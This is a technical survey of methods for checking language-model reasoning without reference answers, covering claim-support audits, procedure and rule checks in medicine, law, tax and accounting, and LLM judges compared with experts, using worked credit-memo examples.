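With a restricted view, the checker caught far more errors, but its false alarm rate rose from about 3% to 11%. Another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, produced the error labels. When Mukherjee and colleagues checked 71 samples by hand, they found problems with the labels in five.

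### The audit, step by step

Kohli and colleagues extend this idea from mathematics to open-ended answers, where a claim may be reasonable without following strictly from anything. They also reduce the language model's role. It labels the relation between a few claims at a time instead of deciding whether a step is correct, and an ordinary program does the rest of the checking.

The program first splits the answer into segments at punctuation marks. The context is segment 1, and the answer's segments follow it. For the credit memos, suppose the context contains the bank's 35% limit and the whole loan file.

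| Segment | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Context | Context |
| 2 | Income is 4,000 a month | Income is 5,800 a month |
| 3 | Debt payments are 1,100 a month | Debt payments, with the new loan, are 1,500 a month |
| 4 | Payments take 27.5% of income | Payments take 25.9% of income |
| 5 | This is under the limit, so approve | This is under the limit, so approve |

The program then lists the possible premise sets for each claim, which are single earlier segments and pairs of them. It includes pairs because a claim often needs two earlier claims together, as segment 4 needs both the income and the payments. Segment 4 has six possible sets: three single segments and three pairs. If the model labels every set, an answer with n segments after the context requires n(n+1)(n+2)/6 labels, which is 20 for this short memo. The investment memos in the study by Luo and colleagues averaged at least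 48 claims, and an answer with 48 claims would require 19,600 labels.

The model gives each relation one of four labels. Three are standard in natural language inference: entailment, contradiction, and neutral (neither of the two). Kohli and colleagues add "implied" for premises that make a claim plausible without establishing it, as when a doctor reasons from symptoms to a likely cause. They instruct the model to use only the information in the premises, and not to treat a claim as supported merely because it shares words with them or comes later in the answer.

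The program then discards neutral relations and keeps contradictions as evidence against the claim. It keeps entailments at any distance, but keeps an implied relation only if the nearest premise is at most two segments back, on the assumption that weak support from further away is often just a similarity of topic. It also drops redundant pairs of premises. For example, the loan file alone entails that existing debts cost 1,100 a month, so pairing it with the income adds nothing.

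The last stage is a backward search from each segment in turn. Its rule is recursive:

supported(claim) = for at least one premise set, supported(every premise in the set)

The program treats the context as supported from the start. It then runs what is called an AND-OR search, because a claim needs only one of its possible justifications to hold (OR), while a justification holds only if every premise in it is supported (AND). The program tries stronger labels first, then closer premises, then smaller sets, so the same labels always give the same result.

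A segment is "supported" if the search can trace it back to the context. It is "unsupported" if it has candidate premises but no route through them reaches the context, and an "orphan" if it has no usable premises. Contradicted segments also fail.

In memo A, the approval depends on the 35% limit and on segment 4. Segment 4 depends on segments 2 and 3, which both follow from the loan file. Every branch traces back to the context, so memo A passes despite the missing loan payment. A model that has learned how banks calculate this ratio might reject the last step, but the method doesn't require it to.

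In memo B, the file contradicts the income of 5,800, so segment 2 fails. Segment 3 passes. Segment 4 depends on both segments, so it is unsupported, as is the approval based on it. A loan officer can trace these failures back to the misread income.

Now suppose the context contains only the question and the 35% limit, so nothing in it supports either memo's income figure. If the audit applies its rule strictly, it treats both the true 4,000 and the false 5,800 as orphans and flags both memos. If it accepts opening figures as given, both memos pass. Either way, it doesn't distinguish the true figure from the false one. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound only if the premises are also true. Memo B's argument is valid, but detecting that it is unsound requires the loan file.

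The same limit applies to any evaluator that sees only a fixed text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes systems designed to avoid this limit by retrieving missing information, such as current prescribing information before accepting a dose. Such a system could in principle open the loan file itself. The survey found uneven gains from these designs on existing tests, but those tests mostly measured agreement with preferences rather than the ability to find missing evidence.

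### How reliable are the labels?

Everything after the labelling is mechanical, so the audit depends on whether the model labels each relation correctly. A program can do some of that work without a model. *VeryTrace* (2026) divides a trace into calculations, deductions and assumptions. A program recomputes the calculations, and a model judges each deduction given only the stated premises. In the credit memos, a program could verify the division in segment 4 with certainty.

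A program can also check deductions if they are first translated into formal logic. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) uses a language model to translate them, then checks them with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. A claim follows from its premises if they can't all be true while the claim is false. The method records contradictory premises separately because they entail every claim. An audit of memo B could have contradictory premises if it used both the file's income of 4,000 and the memo's 5,800.

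A failed check in that study did not count as proof of bad reasoning. The writer may have cited too few premises, so the program retried each failed step with all the original premises. The translation could also be wrong, so the researchers manually reviewed a random sample of 50 of the 1,075 steps that had passed. Formal logic is also poorly suited to "implied" support, which is most of what a clinician or an analyst can offer.

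Analysts' reports don't come as a sequence of steps, so a program must first work out how their claims connect. *FinResearchBench* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to turn each report into a logic tree, with the main conclusion at the top, arguments below it, and evidence such as data points below the arguments. A second prompt then has a model check whether the items directly beneath each argument adequately support it. Memo B would probably pass, because its misread income would count as evidence and the check covers only the arguments.

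To test the extraction, Sun and colleagues generated 100 reports from known trees and compared those trees with the ones the model recovered. Average similarity was 0.72 out of 1, but this score is based only on the number of items, the depth and the width, so two trees with entirely different claims could score 1. The model also seems to have produced trees of roughly similar size whatever the report contained. It extracted an average of 37 items when the true tree had fewer than 25, and 48 when the true tree had 50 or more.

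Several of FinResearchBench's scores reward size directly. The width score, for example, is

width = 33.33 × (average number of branches − 1), capped between 0 and 100

so a report earns full marks for about four branches per item, whether or not they support anything. Sun and colleagues tested the extraction of trees but not whether the support check finds bad arguments. For that, the best evidence comes from medicine.

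### The test on real clinical cases

Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, produced the traces for the 40 urology cases, and Kohli and colleagues split the traces into 305 segments. Two physicians, one with more than 25 years' experience, marked 160 segments as correct, 74 as incorrect and 71 as uncertain, which meant vague, incomplete or only partly true. The researchers counted the incorrect and uncertain segments together as 145 problem segments.

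They then used four open-weight models in two ways. As a direct judge, each model read the case and the trace and marked every segment correct or incorrect. In the audit, the same model only labelled relations. Their summary score, the harmonic mean mentioned in the first section, is called balanced F1. With s for the share of sound segments accepted and d for the detection rate, the formula is

balanced F1 = 2 × s × d / (s + d)

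By this measure, audits scored between 0.55 and 0.58, far above the direct judges' 0.08 to 0.37. The best audit also narrowly beat every direct judge from a commercial developer, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini (0.57) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.56).

However, balanced F1 has a serious weakness, because a checker can score higher just by flagging more segments. A checker that flags a share q of all segments at random accepts 1 − q of the sound segments and detects q of the problem ones, so its score is 2q(1 − q). It scores about 0.10 if it flags 5% of segments and 0.50 if it flags half of them. Much of the difference between 0.08 and 0.55 could therefore come from flagging more segments.

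Detection and false-alarm rates give a different picture, as they did for GPT-OSS-120B in the first section. The table adds the other three models.

| Model | Direct judge: detected / false alarms | Discrimination | Audit: detected / false alarms | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.7% / 5.0% | 15.7 points | 64.1% / 47.5% | 16.6 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% / 2.5% | 7.8 | 58.6% / 43.7% | 14.9 |
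| Gemma 4 | 22.8% / 1.2% | 21.6 | 60.7% / 48.1% | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.1% / 4.4% | −0.3 | 51.0% / 40.6% | 10.4 |

The audit improved discrimination for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, barely changed it for GPT-OSS-120B, and reduced it for Gemma 4. Because there are so few segments, each audit figure has a sampling error of about 11 points either way, so the direction of some of these changes is uncertain. For Qwen3-30B, the audit's result is barely distinguishable from random flagging.

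A random baseline can estimate how much of the rise in balanced F1 comes from stricter flagging alone. It starts with the direct judge's verdicts, then flags randomly chosen segments that the judge accepted until the false-alarm rate equals the audit's. Because the added flags are random, any improvement they bring comes only from flagging more segments.

| Model | Direct judge | Direct judge plus random flags | Audit |
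|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Random flags reproduce about 86% of the reported gain for GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, and about 97% for Gemma 4. A judge told to be stricter would presumably choose its extra flags better than chance, so these percentages are more likely too low than too high.

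The audit compares least favorably with Claude Sonnet 4.6 used as a direct judge. Sonnet flagged 59 of the 145 problem segments (41%) and 16 of the 160 sound ones (10%), a discrimination of 31 points. The best audit flagged 93 problem segments (64%) and 76 sound ones (48%). A physician reviewing the flags would find a real problem in almost four out of five of Sonnet's, against 55% of the audit's. If random flags were added to Sonnet's until its false-alarm rate matched the audit's, it would detect 65% of the problem segments, slightly more than the audit did.

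This comparison isn't quite fair, because Kohli and colleagues ran the audit only with open-weight models. Sonnet might label relations better than those models did, which could improve the audit. None of these models was among the strongest by late 2026, and a judge's verdicts may be easier to improve than an audit's.

The direct judges' prompt also put them at a disadvantage. It defined a correct step as one that was clinically appropriate, supported by the case and consistent, but didn't mention vague or incomplete statements. Nearly half of the problem segments were in the "uncertain" group, so a judge could follow the prompt exactly and still accept many segments that counted as problems. Each judge had a single fixed prompt, so the study lacks an obvious comparison between the audit and a direct judge with a stricter prompt.

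### The case for the audit

Kohli and colleagues are right that direct judges accepted too much. The most sensitive one, GPT-5.4-mini, still missed 57% of the problem segments, and Qwen3-30B missed 96%. In a clinic, an evaluator that approves nearly everything is of little use however rarely it raises a false alarm. (How direct judges behave on other tasks is a separate question.)

Their second argument is that the audit shows where in an answer the support fails. One of their cases illustrates this well, though not entirely in the audit's favour. The patient, who had come for follow-up after testicular pain, had a varicocele (a group of enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urinary opening. The model recommended reassurance and monitoring, with no further imaging or referral. The physicians wanted yearly ultrasound and an assessment of how he was urinating. The audit flagged six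 of the nine segments, including both the reassurance and the advice against imaging.

The first of those flags caught a real error, but only because the audit had wrongly rejected another segment. The search found one candidate justification for the reassuring recommendation, made up of two earlier segments. The audit accepted the first, which stated that the varicocele was relevant. The second, which stated that an emergency was unlikely, was an orphan, so the justification failed. But the physicians had marked the second segment correct. If the audit had accepted it, as it should have, it would also have accepted the bad recommendation.

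The pruning rule may have caused that false alarm. An implied relation counts only if its nearest premise is at most two segments back, and the case description is segment 1. From segment 4 onwards, the rule as written therefore discards any implied relation whose only premise is the case description. Such relations are probably the most common kind of support in clinical reasoning.

It might also explain part of a difference that Kohli and colleagues found between the two subjects they tested. In medicine, 38% to 46% of segments were orphans and only 6% to 10% were unsupported. In mathematics, 26% to 32% were orphans and 23% to 33% were unsupported. They conclude that medical traces tend to introduce plausible claims without anchoring them, while mathematical traces fail because the chain of reasoning breaks. That may well be true, but a rule that discards weak, distant support would produce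 more orphans in medicine even if both kinds of trace were equally well argued. Running the audit again with the case description exempt from the distance rule would help separate the two explanations.

### The mathematics control

The mathematical traces came from *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of solutions by leading models to recent Olympiad problems. Kohli and colleagues used 100 problems with 916 segments. Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or follows from an earlier mistake. This rule should suit the audit, because its search fails any claim that depends on a failed premise.

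| Model | Balanced F1: direct judge | Balanced F1: audit | Discrimination: direct judge | Discrimination: audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 49 points | 32 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 45 | 33 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 34 | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.47 | 0.60 | 28 | 27 |

The audit discriminated much better in mathematics than in medicine, as one might expect, since each step in mathematics is supposed to follow strictly from earlier ones. But direct judging was clearly better for the two GPT-OSS models and about equal for the others. The large gains in balanced F1 for Gemma 4 and Qwen3-30B almost disappear when measured by discrimination. Kohli and colleagues call the audit more stable across subjects. This is true of its balanced F1, but its discrimination fell by roughly half or more between mathematics and medicine for every model.

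### A newer audit for search agents

*Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) audits agents that alternate between searching for documents and reasoning about them. Its system, GraphRail, uses a small model to turn the question, the documents and the reasoning into short statements of the form "applicant, monthly income, 4,000". A fixed procedure then compares the three sets. It can report that the agent never found the evidence the question required, or that a claim has no support in the documents or conflicts with them. Only documents the agent retrieved before making a claim can support it, so a lucky guess still counts as unsupported even if a later search confirms it.

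Such a check is needed even when the final answer is correct. People reviewed 500 traces for each of three sets of questions that take several lookups, and found errors in 20% to 55% of the traces that ended in a correct answer. GraphRail, using a four-billion-parameter model for extraction, detected 91% to 99% of all faulty traces from one agent, Search-R1, compared with 56% to 62% for GPT-4.1-mini as a direct judge.

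Jeon and colleagues rank the methods mainly by F6, which combines precision and recall like the F2 formula used for legal answers but gives recall far more weight. Faulty traces made up 55%, 83% and 94% of the three sets, so a checker that flagged every trace without reading it would have an F6 of 98, 99 and nearly 100 out of 100. GraphRail scored lower with the same model, at 94, 91 and 98.

The false-alarm rates can also be estimated from the published precision and recall. On HotpotQA, the set with the most sound traces, GraphRail flagged roughly 84% of the sound traces, while GPT-4.1-mini, the direct judge, flagged about 14%. Discrimination is therefore about 12 points for GraphRail and 42 for the direct judge. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it is about 29 points for GraphRail and 53 for the direct judge.

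GraphRail's diagnoses may still help repair answers, even if they are a poor basis for rejecting them. When Jeon and colleagues fed the diagnoses back to Search-R1 while it worked, the share of exactly correct answers on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 38.8% to 46.4%. The same feedback slightly lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets for agents using ReAct, an older method of alternating reasoning and search.

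## How can an answer be checked against the procedure an expert must follow?

Memo A passed the support audit because its fault, the missing loan payment, can be found only by comparing the memo with the bank's lending procedure. Much professional work follows such a procedure. Clinicians compute risk scores from published criteria, lawyers apply rules to facts, and accountants prepare statements whose totals must agree. A checker can compare a trace with the steps the procedure requires without needing a reference answer.

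Checking an answer against a procedure is difficult when the reasoning is written in ordinary prose, because one sentence may contain several steps or only part of one. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a model to write its reasoning like the log of a computer program. Each entry names a step from a fixed vocabulary and lists the step's inputs and outputs. The language model carries out the steps itself instead of running them as code, so a step can be as loose as "find the patient's temperature in this note".

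In that format, the two credit memos might look like this:

| Required step | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|
| Read monthly income | 4,000 | 5,800 |
| Read existing debt payments | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Read the new loan's payment | (no such step) | 400 |
| Add the payments | (no such step) | 1,500 |
| Divide by income | 27.5% | 25.9% |
| Compare with the 35% limit | Under, approve | Under, approve |

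An audit is a query on this log, such as "the trace has exactly one step that reads the new loan's payment". Memo A fails that query and memo B passes it. More queries like this wouldn't catch memo B, because they don't test whether the income was read correctly. Claim checking would catch memo B but pass memo A.

The list of required steps has to come from outside the trace. One of Leng and colleagues' queries takes the list of rules that the model wrote in its first step and checks that the model evaluated each of them. A model that left a rule off its own list would pass. Memo A would pass a query like that if its first step had listed only the existing debts, so the bank should take the list from its lending policy instead. (A model can also write a required step just for show, which is a separate problem.)

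### Medical scores and formulas

Leng and colleagues tested their audits on a revised version of MedCalc-Bench, the medical calculation test whose faulty labels were mentioned in the first section. Some of its questions use a set of rules. The SIRS score, for example, counts how many signs of body-wide inflammation a patient has, and the model must check each sign separately. For other questions, the model puts values from the patient's note into a formula. The trained model, which has 7 billion parameters, answered 84% of the formula questions correctly but only 43% of the rule questions.

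The table shows two audits for each kind of question. The last two columns give detection and false-alarm rates calculated from the published figures, counting a wrong final answer as the fault to detect.

| Audit | Traces that fail | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: one evaluation step per rule | 14% | 21% | 47% | 20% | 7% |
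| Rules: points added up correctly | 20% | 26% | 48% | 27% | 12% |
| Formulas: result in the proper format | 22% | 77% | 86% | 32% | 20% |
| Formulas: arithmetic exactly right | 49% | 84% | 83% | 48% | 49% |

In the first row, 140 of 1,000 traces fail the audit. Of these, 29 (21%) have the right answer and 111 have a wrong one. Of the 860 that pass, 404 have the right answer and 456 have a wrong one. The audit therefore flags 111 of 567 wrong answers (20%) and 29 of 433 right ones (7%), a discrimination of 13 percentage points.

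The signal is real but weak. The difference in accuracy between failing and passing traces was statistically significant for both rule audits but not for the formula audits, and the arithmetic audit was no better than flagging at random. The arithmetic audit required exact equality, while the benchmark accepts any answer within a set tolerance of the correct one, so much of what the audit flagged was probably harmless rounding.

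The rule audits look worse in the table than they are, for two reasons. First, if a patient doesn't have the sign that a rule covers, skipping that rule leaves the score unchanged. The table counts flagging such a trace as a false alarm, but a hospital that requires clinicians to check every sign would want to know about it. Second, many of the label errors that Ye and colleagues found may remain, because Leng and colleagues describe correcting labels for only one calculator, the Glasgow Coma Scale. Some of the "wrong" answers that the audits missed may therefore have been right.

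Even so, the detection rate is low mostly for the simpler reason that a model can take every step and get the steps wrong. Leng and colleagues also showed two worked examples of the format to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size. On the rule questions, about 98% of its traces had one evaluation step per rule, but only 31% of its answers were correct. It made its mistakes within the individual steps, as in memo B.

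### Audits that learn what is typical

Someone has to write those queries by hand for each task. Leng and colleagues also tried a method that avoids this, which they call a typicality audit. It reduces each trace to its sequence of step names, such as "read, evaluate, add, read, evaluate, add", and fits a statistical model to the sequences from many traces. The audit treats traces with improbable sequences as suspect. It never uses the correct answers.

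Scoring traces by how typical they are worked at least as well on the trained model as the handwritten queries. Even a version that used only how often each step name occurs separated better traces from worse ones. On rule questions, accuracy was 32% in the least typical third of traces and 57% in the most typical third. Flagging the least typical third would flag about 40% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. On formula questions, it would flag 57% of the wrong answers and 29% of the right ones, a difference of 28 percentage points. Part of this separation may only reflect length, because longer sequences are usually less probable, and a score with more rules takes more steps and offers more chances to go wrong.

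The method failed on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 Anthropic model that Leng and colleagues prompted, but did not train, to use the format. On rule questions, its least typical traces were correct 47% of the time and its most typical 33%, although the difference was not statistically significant. Flagging the least typical third would have flagged about 29% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones.

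Leng and colleagues suggest that a model with a high error rate may make its errors in typical traces. That is possible, but I doubt it is the whole explanation, because their own model was wrong on 57% of the rule questions, nearly as often as Claude (61%), and the audit worked there. The method's main attraction was that it needed no labels, but for now a bank or hospital would need some labelled cases from its own model to learn whether "typical" means "better" for that model.

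### Looking for required words

Most models write free-form prose, which has no named steps to query. A simple substitute is to search the text for words that a proper analysis would contain.

Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026), in *AMLworld-Compact*, applied this kind of check to money-laundering detection. They gave seven open-weight models a text description of the transfers around a bank account and asked whether a transaction was illicit. The data are synthetic, so the correct verdicts are known. An analyst would look for patterns such as "fan-out", in which one account sends money to many others. The check therefore required each reasoning trace to mention at least two kinds of transaction feature, two named laundering patterns and two kinds of structural marker.

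Of 1,000 audited traces, 470 led to a correct verdict and 530 to an incorrect one. The required words appeared in 84.5% of the correct traces and 56.2% of the incorrect ones, a difference of 28 points, which is about twice that of the rule audits in medicine. A bank that flagged every trace without these words would catch 43.8% of the incorrect verdicts and wrongly flag 15.5% of the correct ones.

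I would not take this as evidence that searching for words works better than checking steps. The 1,000 traces included 148 empty ones, which fail the check automatically. Detecting empty traces is useful but doesn't require a procedure. If all 148 belonged to incorrect verdicts, the check would have flagged only 22% of the incorrect verdicts that came with any reasoning, and its discrimination on non-empty traces would be about 6 points.

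The models also had little chance of reasoning well, because the prompts contained a placeholder instead of the transaction's identifier, and about 9% of them left out the transaction altogether. A third of the transactions in the test set were illicit, and so were about a third of those the models flagged, which is no better than flagging at random. Yet more than half of the incorrect verdicts came with all the required vocabulary. Nitarach and colleagues conclude that passing the check doesn't establish that an answer is correct, and point out that the check never tests whether the transfers support the words.

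### The five parts of a legal answer

Law schools teach a procedure called FIRAC, which is easier to recognise in prose. A legal answer should state the facts, identify the issue, give the rule, apply the rule to the facts and reach a conclusion.

A question from the Brazilian bar exam shows the parts. Two brothers rent out a house under a contract that makes the tenant pay all taxes on it, and the municipality later sues the brothers for unpaid property tax (the facts). Can the municipality collect from them despite the contract (the issue)? Under Brazil's tax code, a private agreement generally can't change who owes a tax to the state (the rule). The contract may give the brothers a claim against the tenant, but it doesn't bind the municipality (the application). The suit is therefore proper (the conclusion).

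A checker that requires all five parts would be of little use if models tend to make mistakes within a part rather than omit one. Calais, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, offer the best evidence on where models fail. They took 3,123 multiple-choice questions from the exam, with explanations written for students by law professors, and had a language model sort each explanation into the five parts. They then gave 17 models the parts one at a time, keeping earlier parts in view, and recorded accuracy at each stage. They also added a stage in which the models saw the name of the relevant statute but not its content.

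| Model | Question only | Facts and issue | Plus name of statute | Plus content of rule | Plus application | Plus conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning effort) | 95% | 94% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Sabiá-3 | 77% | 77% | 79% | 89% | 95% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 66% | 67% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 64% | 64% | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| Jurema-7B | 67% | 63% | 59% | 70% | 87% | 84% |

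Providing the content of the applicable rule helped every model, with Gemma 3 gaining 21 points, while identifying the statute alone hardly helped. The weaker models apparently hadn't learned the content of the law well enough to apply it from the correct citation.

The professors wrote their explanations with the correct option in mind, and the "rule" in each one is the particular provision that settles the question, so part of the gain may come from the choice of provision. The gain also varied by area of law. Averaged over the models, the content of the rule added 30 points in electoral law but only 11 in criminal law, where showing how the rule applies added another 17.

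Jurema-7B is a small model specialised in Brazilian law. Giving it the name of the right statute lowered its accuracy by 4 points. Calais and colleagues examined cases where the citation had led to a wrong answer, and by far the most common fault was a misstated rule. In one case, the question concerned a contract's penalty for late performance. The Civil Code lets a judge reduce such a penalty if it is excessive, but Jurema classified it as a different kind of fine and answered that no judge could reduce it.

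Because the prompt required Jurema to fill in all five parts, a check for missing parts would detect few faults in answers like that one. A check that the cited statute exists would also miss the fault. Catching it requires comparing the stated rule with the text of the statute, using a factual metric that takes the statute as its source document.

Calais and colleagues also propose a stricter score that counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly at every stage. This lowers the accuracy of mid-sized models by up to 30 points, which suggests that many of their correct answers were lucky or fragile. But the method needs a professor's explanation for every question. A law firm can use it to learn which part of a given model's answers to check most carefully, but not to check a new memo.

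### Running the procedure as a program

If a procedure is precise enough, a computer can carry it out, not just check that someone followed it. The standard example is SARA, a test of reasoning about American tax law. According to *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), SARA has nine sections of the tax code and 376 short invented cases. In 100 cases the question is how much tax a person owes, and in the other 276 it is whether a statement about the case follows from the law.

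*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) introduces SARA and describes a second version of it in Prolog, a programming language for logic. SARA's creators translated each subsection of the statutes by hand into a rule that is true if the subsection applies, and each case into a list of facts. A single query then answers each of the 376 cases correctly.

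A similar program in *DeonticBench* (2026) translates a tax rule directly into code. For a surviving spouse, tax is 15% of taxable income up to 36,900 dollars. Between 36,900 and 89,150 dollars, it is 5,535 dollars plus 28% of the amount above 36,900. On a taxable income of 50,000 dollars, the program computes 5,535 + 0.28 × 13,100, which is 9,203 dollars. Many legal rules have exceptions, and *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes Catala, a programming language that lets an exception override the general rule.

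The bank's rule is much shorter:

decline if (existing payments + new payment) / income > 0.35

With the figures from the loan file, this gives 37.5% and declines the loan. It finds the fault in memo A and also produces the correct decision, which the bank can use as a reference answer. A program can supply the missing reference answer for any part of a job that it can do reliably.

The perfect score on SARA is less impressive than it sounds because people interpreted all the text and translated it into Prolog. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) adds that SARA's creators had edited the statutes to make them self-contained and unambiguous. Real statutes refer to one another and use words like "reasonable", which someone must interpret before translating them into Prolog.

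Real cases also arrive as prose, and someone has to turn them into facts. Researchers increasingly use a language model for that job and have the program apply the rules. This prevents calculation errors and skipped steps, but not reading errors. If the model enters memo B's income of 5,800, the bank's program will approve the loan. A mistake in the program is worse because it affects every case that reaches it, as with the faulty tax program in the first section.

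### Accounting identities

In company accounts, many such rules are already equations. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity. Net income on the income statement must match net income on the cash flow statement, and the closing cash balance must match the cash on the balance sheet. A program can check these equations, called accounting identities, without being given the correct figures.

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) measured how many errors can be caught by checking accounting identities. It took the financial statements of 43 large American companies, changed one figure at a time by between 0.5% and 20% or more, and ran a program that checked 15 identities. The program detected 52.8% of the errors and raised no false alarms. When its tolerance was tight, detection depended on whether an identity covered the altered figure and hardly at all on the size of the change. The program found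 every error that broke a link between two statements but only 14% of the inconsistencies between one year and the next.

The obvious remedy is to add more rules. With 30 rules, the program detected every error, but it also flagged all 43 sound sets of statements, so discrimination fell from 53 points to zero. The extra rules were the kind that hold only if the statements list every item. One of them equated capital expenditure with cash spent on investing, which fails as soon as a company buys another company. (The zero false alarms with 15 rules are a little flattering too, because Panda had prepared the sound statements so that those identities held exactly.)

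Language models made the same mistake. Panda gave 14 of them a checklist of accounting relations, and nine, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrongly flagged at least 95% of the sound statements. He examined 41 false alarms from GPT-4.1 and found the arithmetic correct in 39. In Cisco's accounts, for example, the model added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged the statement because it listed total current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference consisted of current assets that the simplified statement didn't list.

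The checklist was partly to blame, as Panda acknowledges, because it presented simplified subtotals as relations to check. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, had the same checklist and flagged none of the sound statements. It initially detected all the errors, but stray decimals had revealed some of them. Once Panda had rounded the altered figures like the others, it detected 79%. So a good model can use some judgement about when each step of a procedure applies, but it would be unwise to assume that a newer model will.

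Real filings are much longer and more tangled. American companies report in XBRL, a format that attaches a standard label to every figure and records which figures should add up to which. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinAuditing*, built 1,102 test items from errors that an industry committee's automatic rules had found in real filings. Each item has about 34,000 tokens on average. They gave 13 models three tasks:

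| Task | Best result |
|---|---|
| Find the figures with the wrong label | At least one found in 12% of items (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Name the type of a faulty relation between two labels, from three options | 92% correct (GPT-4o) |
| Report a figure and compute what it should have been | 14% correct (Fin-o1-14B) |

The 92% doesn't show whether the model can detect a faulty relation, because the prompt stated that the relation was faulty and required only the type of fault. The 14% understates the models' ability. Fin-o1-14B failed to produce an answer in the required format 71% of the time, but was right nearly half the time when it did. Each model could write at most 512 tokens, which is very little for a model that reasons at length before it answers.

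Newer results are far better, mainly because programs do the calculation. *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 new cases for the same computing task and gave models tools that look up figures, follow the links between them and run the committee's rules. The rule-checking programs got 86.7% right without any language model. A single agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same tools got 68.6%. A system of three agents got 87.7%, one point more than the programs alone.

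That system also enforces a procedure while the agents work. The two agents that investigate a case normally can't submit a report until they have run all the required checks. If one tries, the system rejects the attempt and lists the missing checks. Removing this restriction on a sample of 300 cases lowered the score by 3.3 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and did not lower it with Sonnet 4.6. Removing the checks themselves lowered the score by 60 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 27 points with Sonnet 4.6.

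When the programs' rules are incomplete, letting the agents report violations that the programs missed can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the model. When Wang, Ai and colleagues narrowed one of the rules and made the agents accept the programs' results, accuracy with Sonnet fell from 86.7% to 69.7%. Letting Sonnet report missed violations raised it to 84.3%, but letting Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model, do the same lowered its accuracy by almost 9 points.

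All 1,000 cases contained a real violation, so these scores don't include a false-alarm rate. Panda's 30 rules would also have looked excellent on a test with no sound statements.

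## Can a language model judge reasoning without knowing the answer?

Written procedures cover only part of most professional work. No checklist can settle how much weight a lender should give to an applicant's new job, or how far a doctor should trust a borderline test result. For such questions, an evaluator can describe good work in ordinary language and have an LLM grade the answer against that description.

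The judge's instructions usually include a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what earns each mark. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of health advice, five judge models each received the full rubric, four examples with human scores and an instruction not to favour long answers. Each model returned a score on each of 11 criteria and a short justification. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes how to write such a rubric. Senior experts grade the same outputs and explain their reasoning in interviews. A small team then turns the interviews into draft standards and revises them until outside experts apply them consistently.

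*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three judging formats. A judge can score one text on one criterion, such as how succinct a summary is, often from 1 to 5. It can compare two discharge summaries for the same patient and pick the better organised one. It can also answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether part of a patient letter contains an error. In law, Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected scores and paired choices from practising attorneys on the same 30 tasks to compare the two formats.

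The evaluator also decides what the judge sees. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes one prompt with only a question and two answers, and another that adds a reference answer. For the credit memos, a bank could show the judge the loan file but not the correct decision, because the bank doesn't have it.

### Agreement with experts

The main argument for LLM judges is speed. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, OpenAI's o3-mini graded a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds on average, compared with 10 minutes for a human. Its scores also agreed well with those of human experts, with an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement.

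Other medical studies found similar agreement. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a language model sorted a chatbot's answers to surgical patients into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852). In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a jury of models matched physicians at checking facts in clinical summaries. Both tasks were well defined and had explicit criteria.

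A model judge's agreement with experts can vary widely between criteria. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* used a model judge to grade thousands of conversations with rheumatology chatbots. The judge's agreement with physicians was substantial on safety and correctness but weak on whether the answers followed guidelines.

In *LLMs as Medical Evaluators Show Correlation With Pediatricians*, Gershon, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues had three paediatricians and four OpenAI models grade 51 answers from a hospital chatbot. The models' average correlation with the doctors ranged from 0.25 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.51 for o3-mini, and the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. GPT-4 Turbo had both the highest correlation on a single criterion (0.77 on faithfulness) and the lowest (−0.2 on whether the advice was actionable). With 51 answers, −0.2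 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

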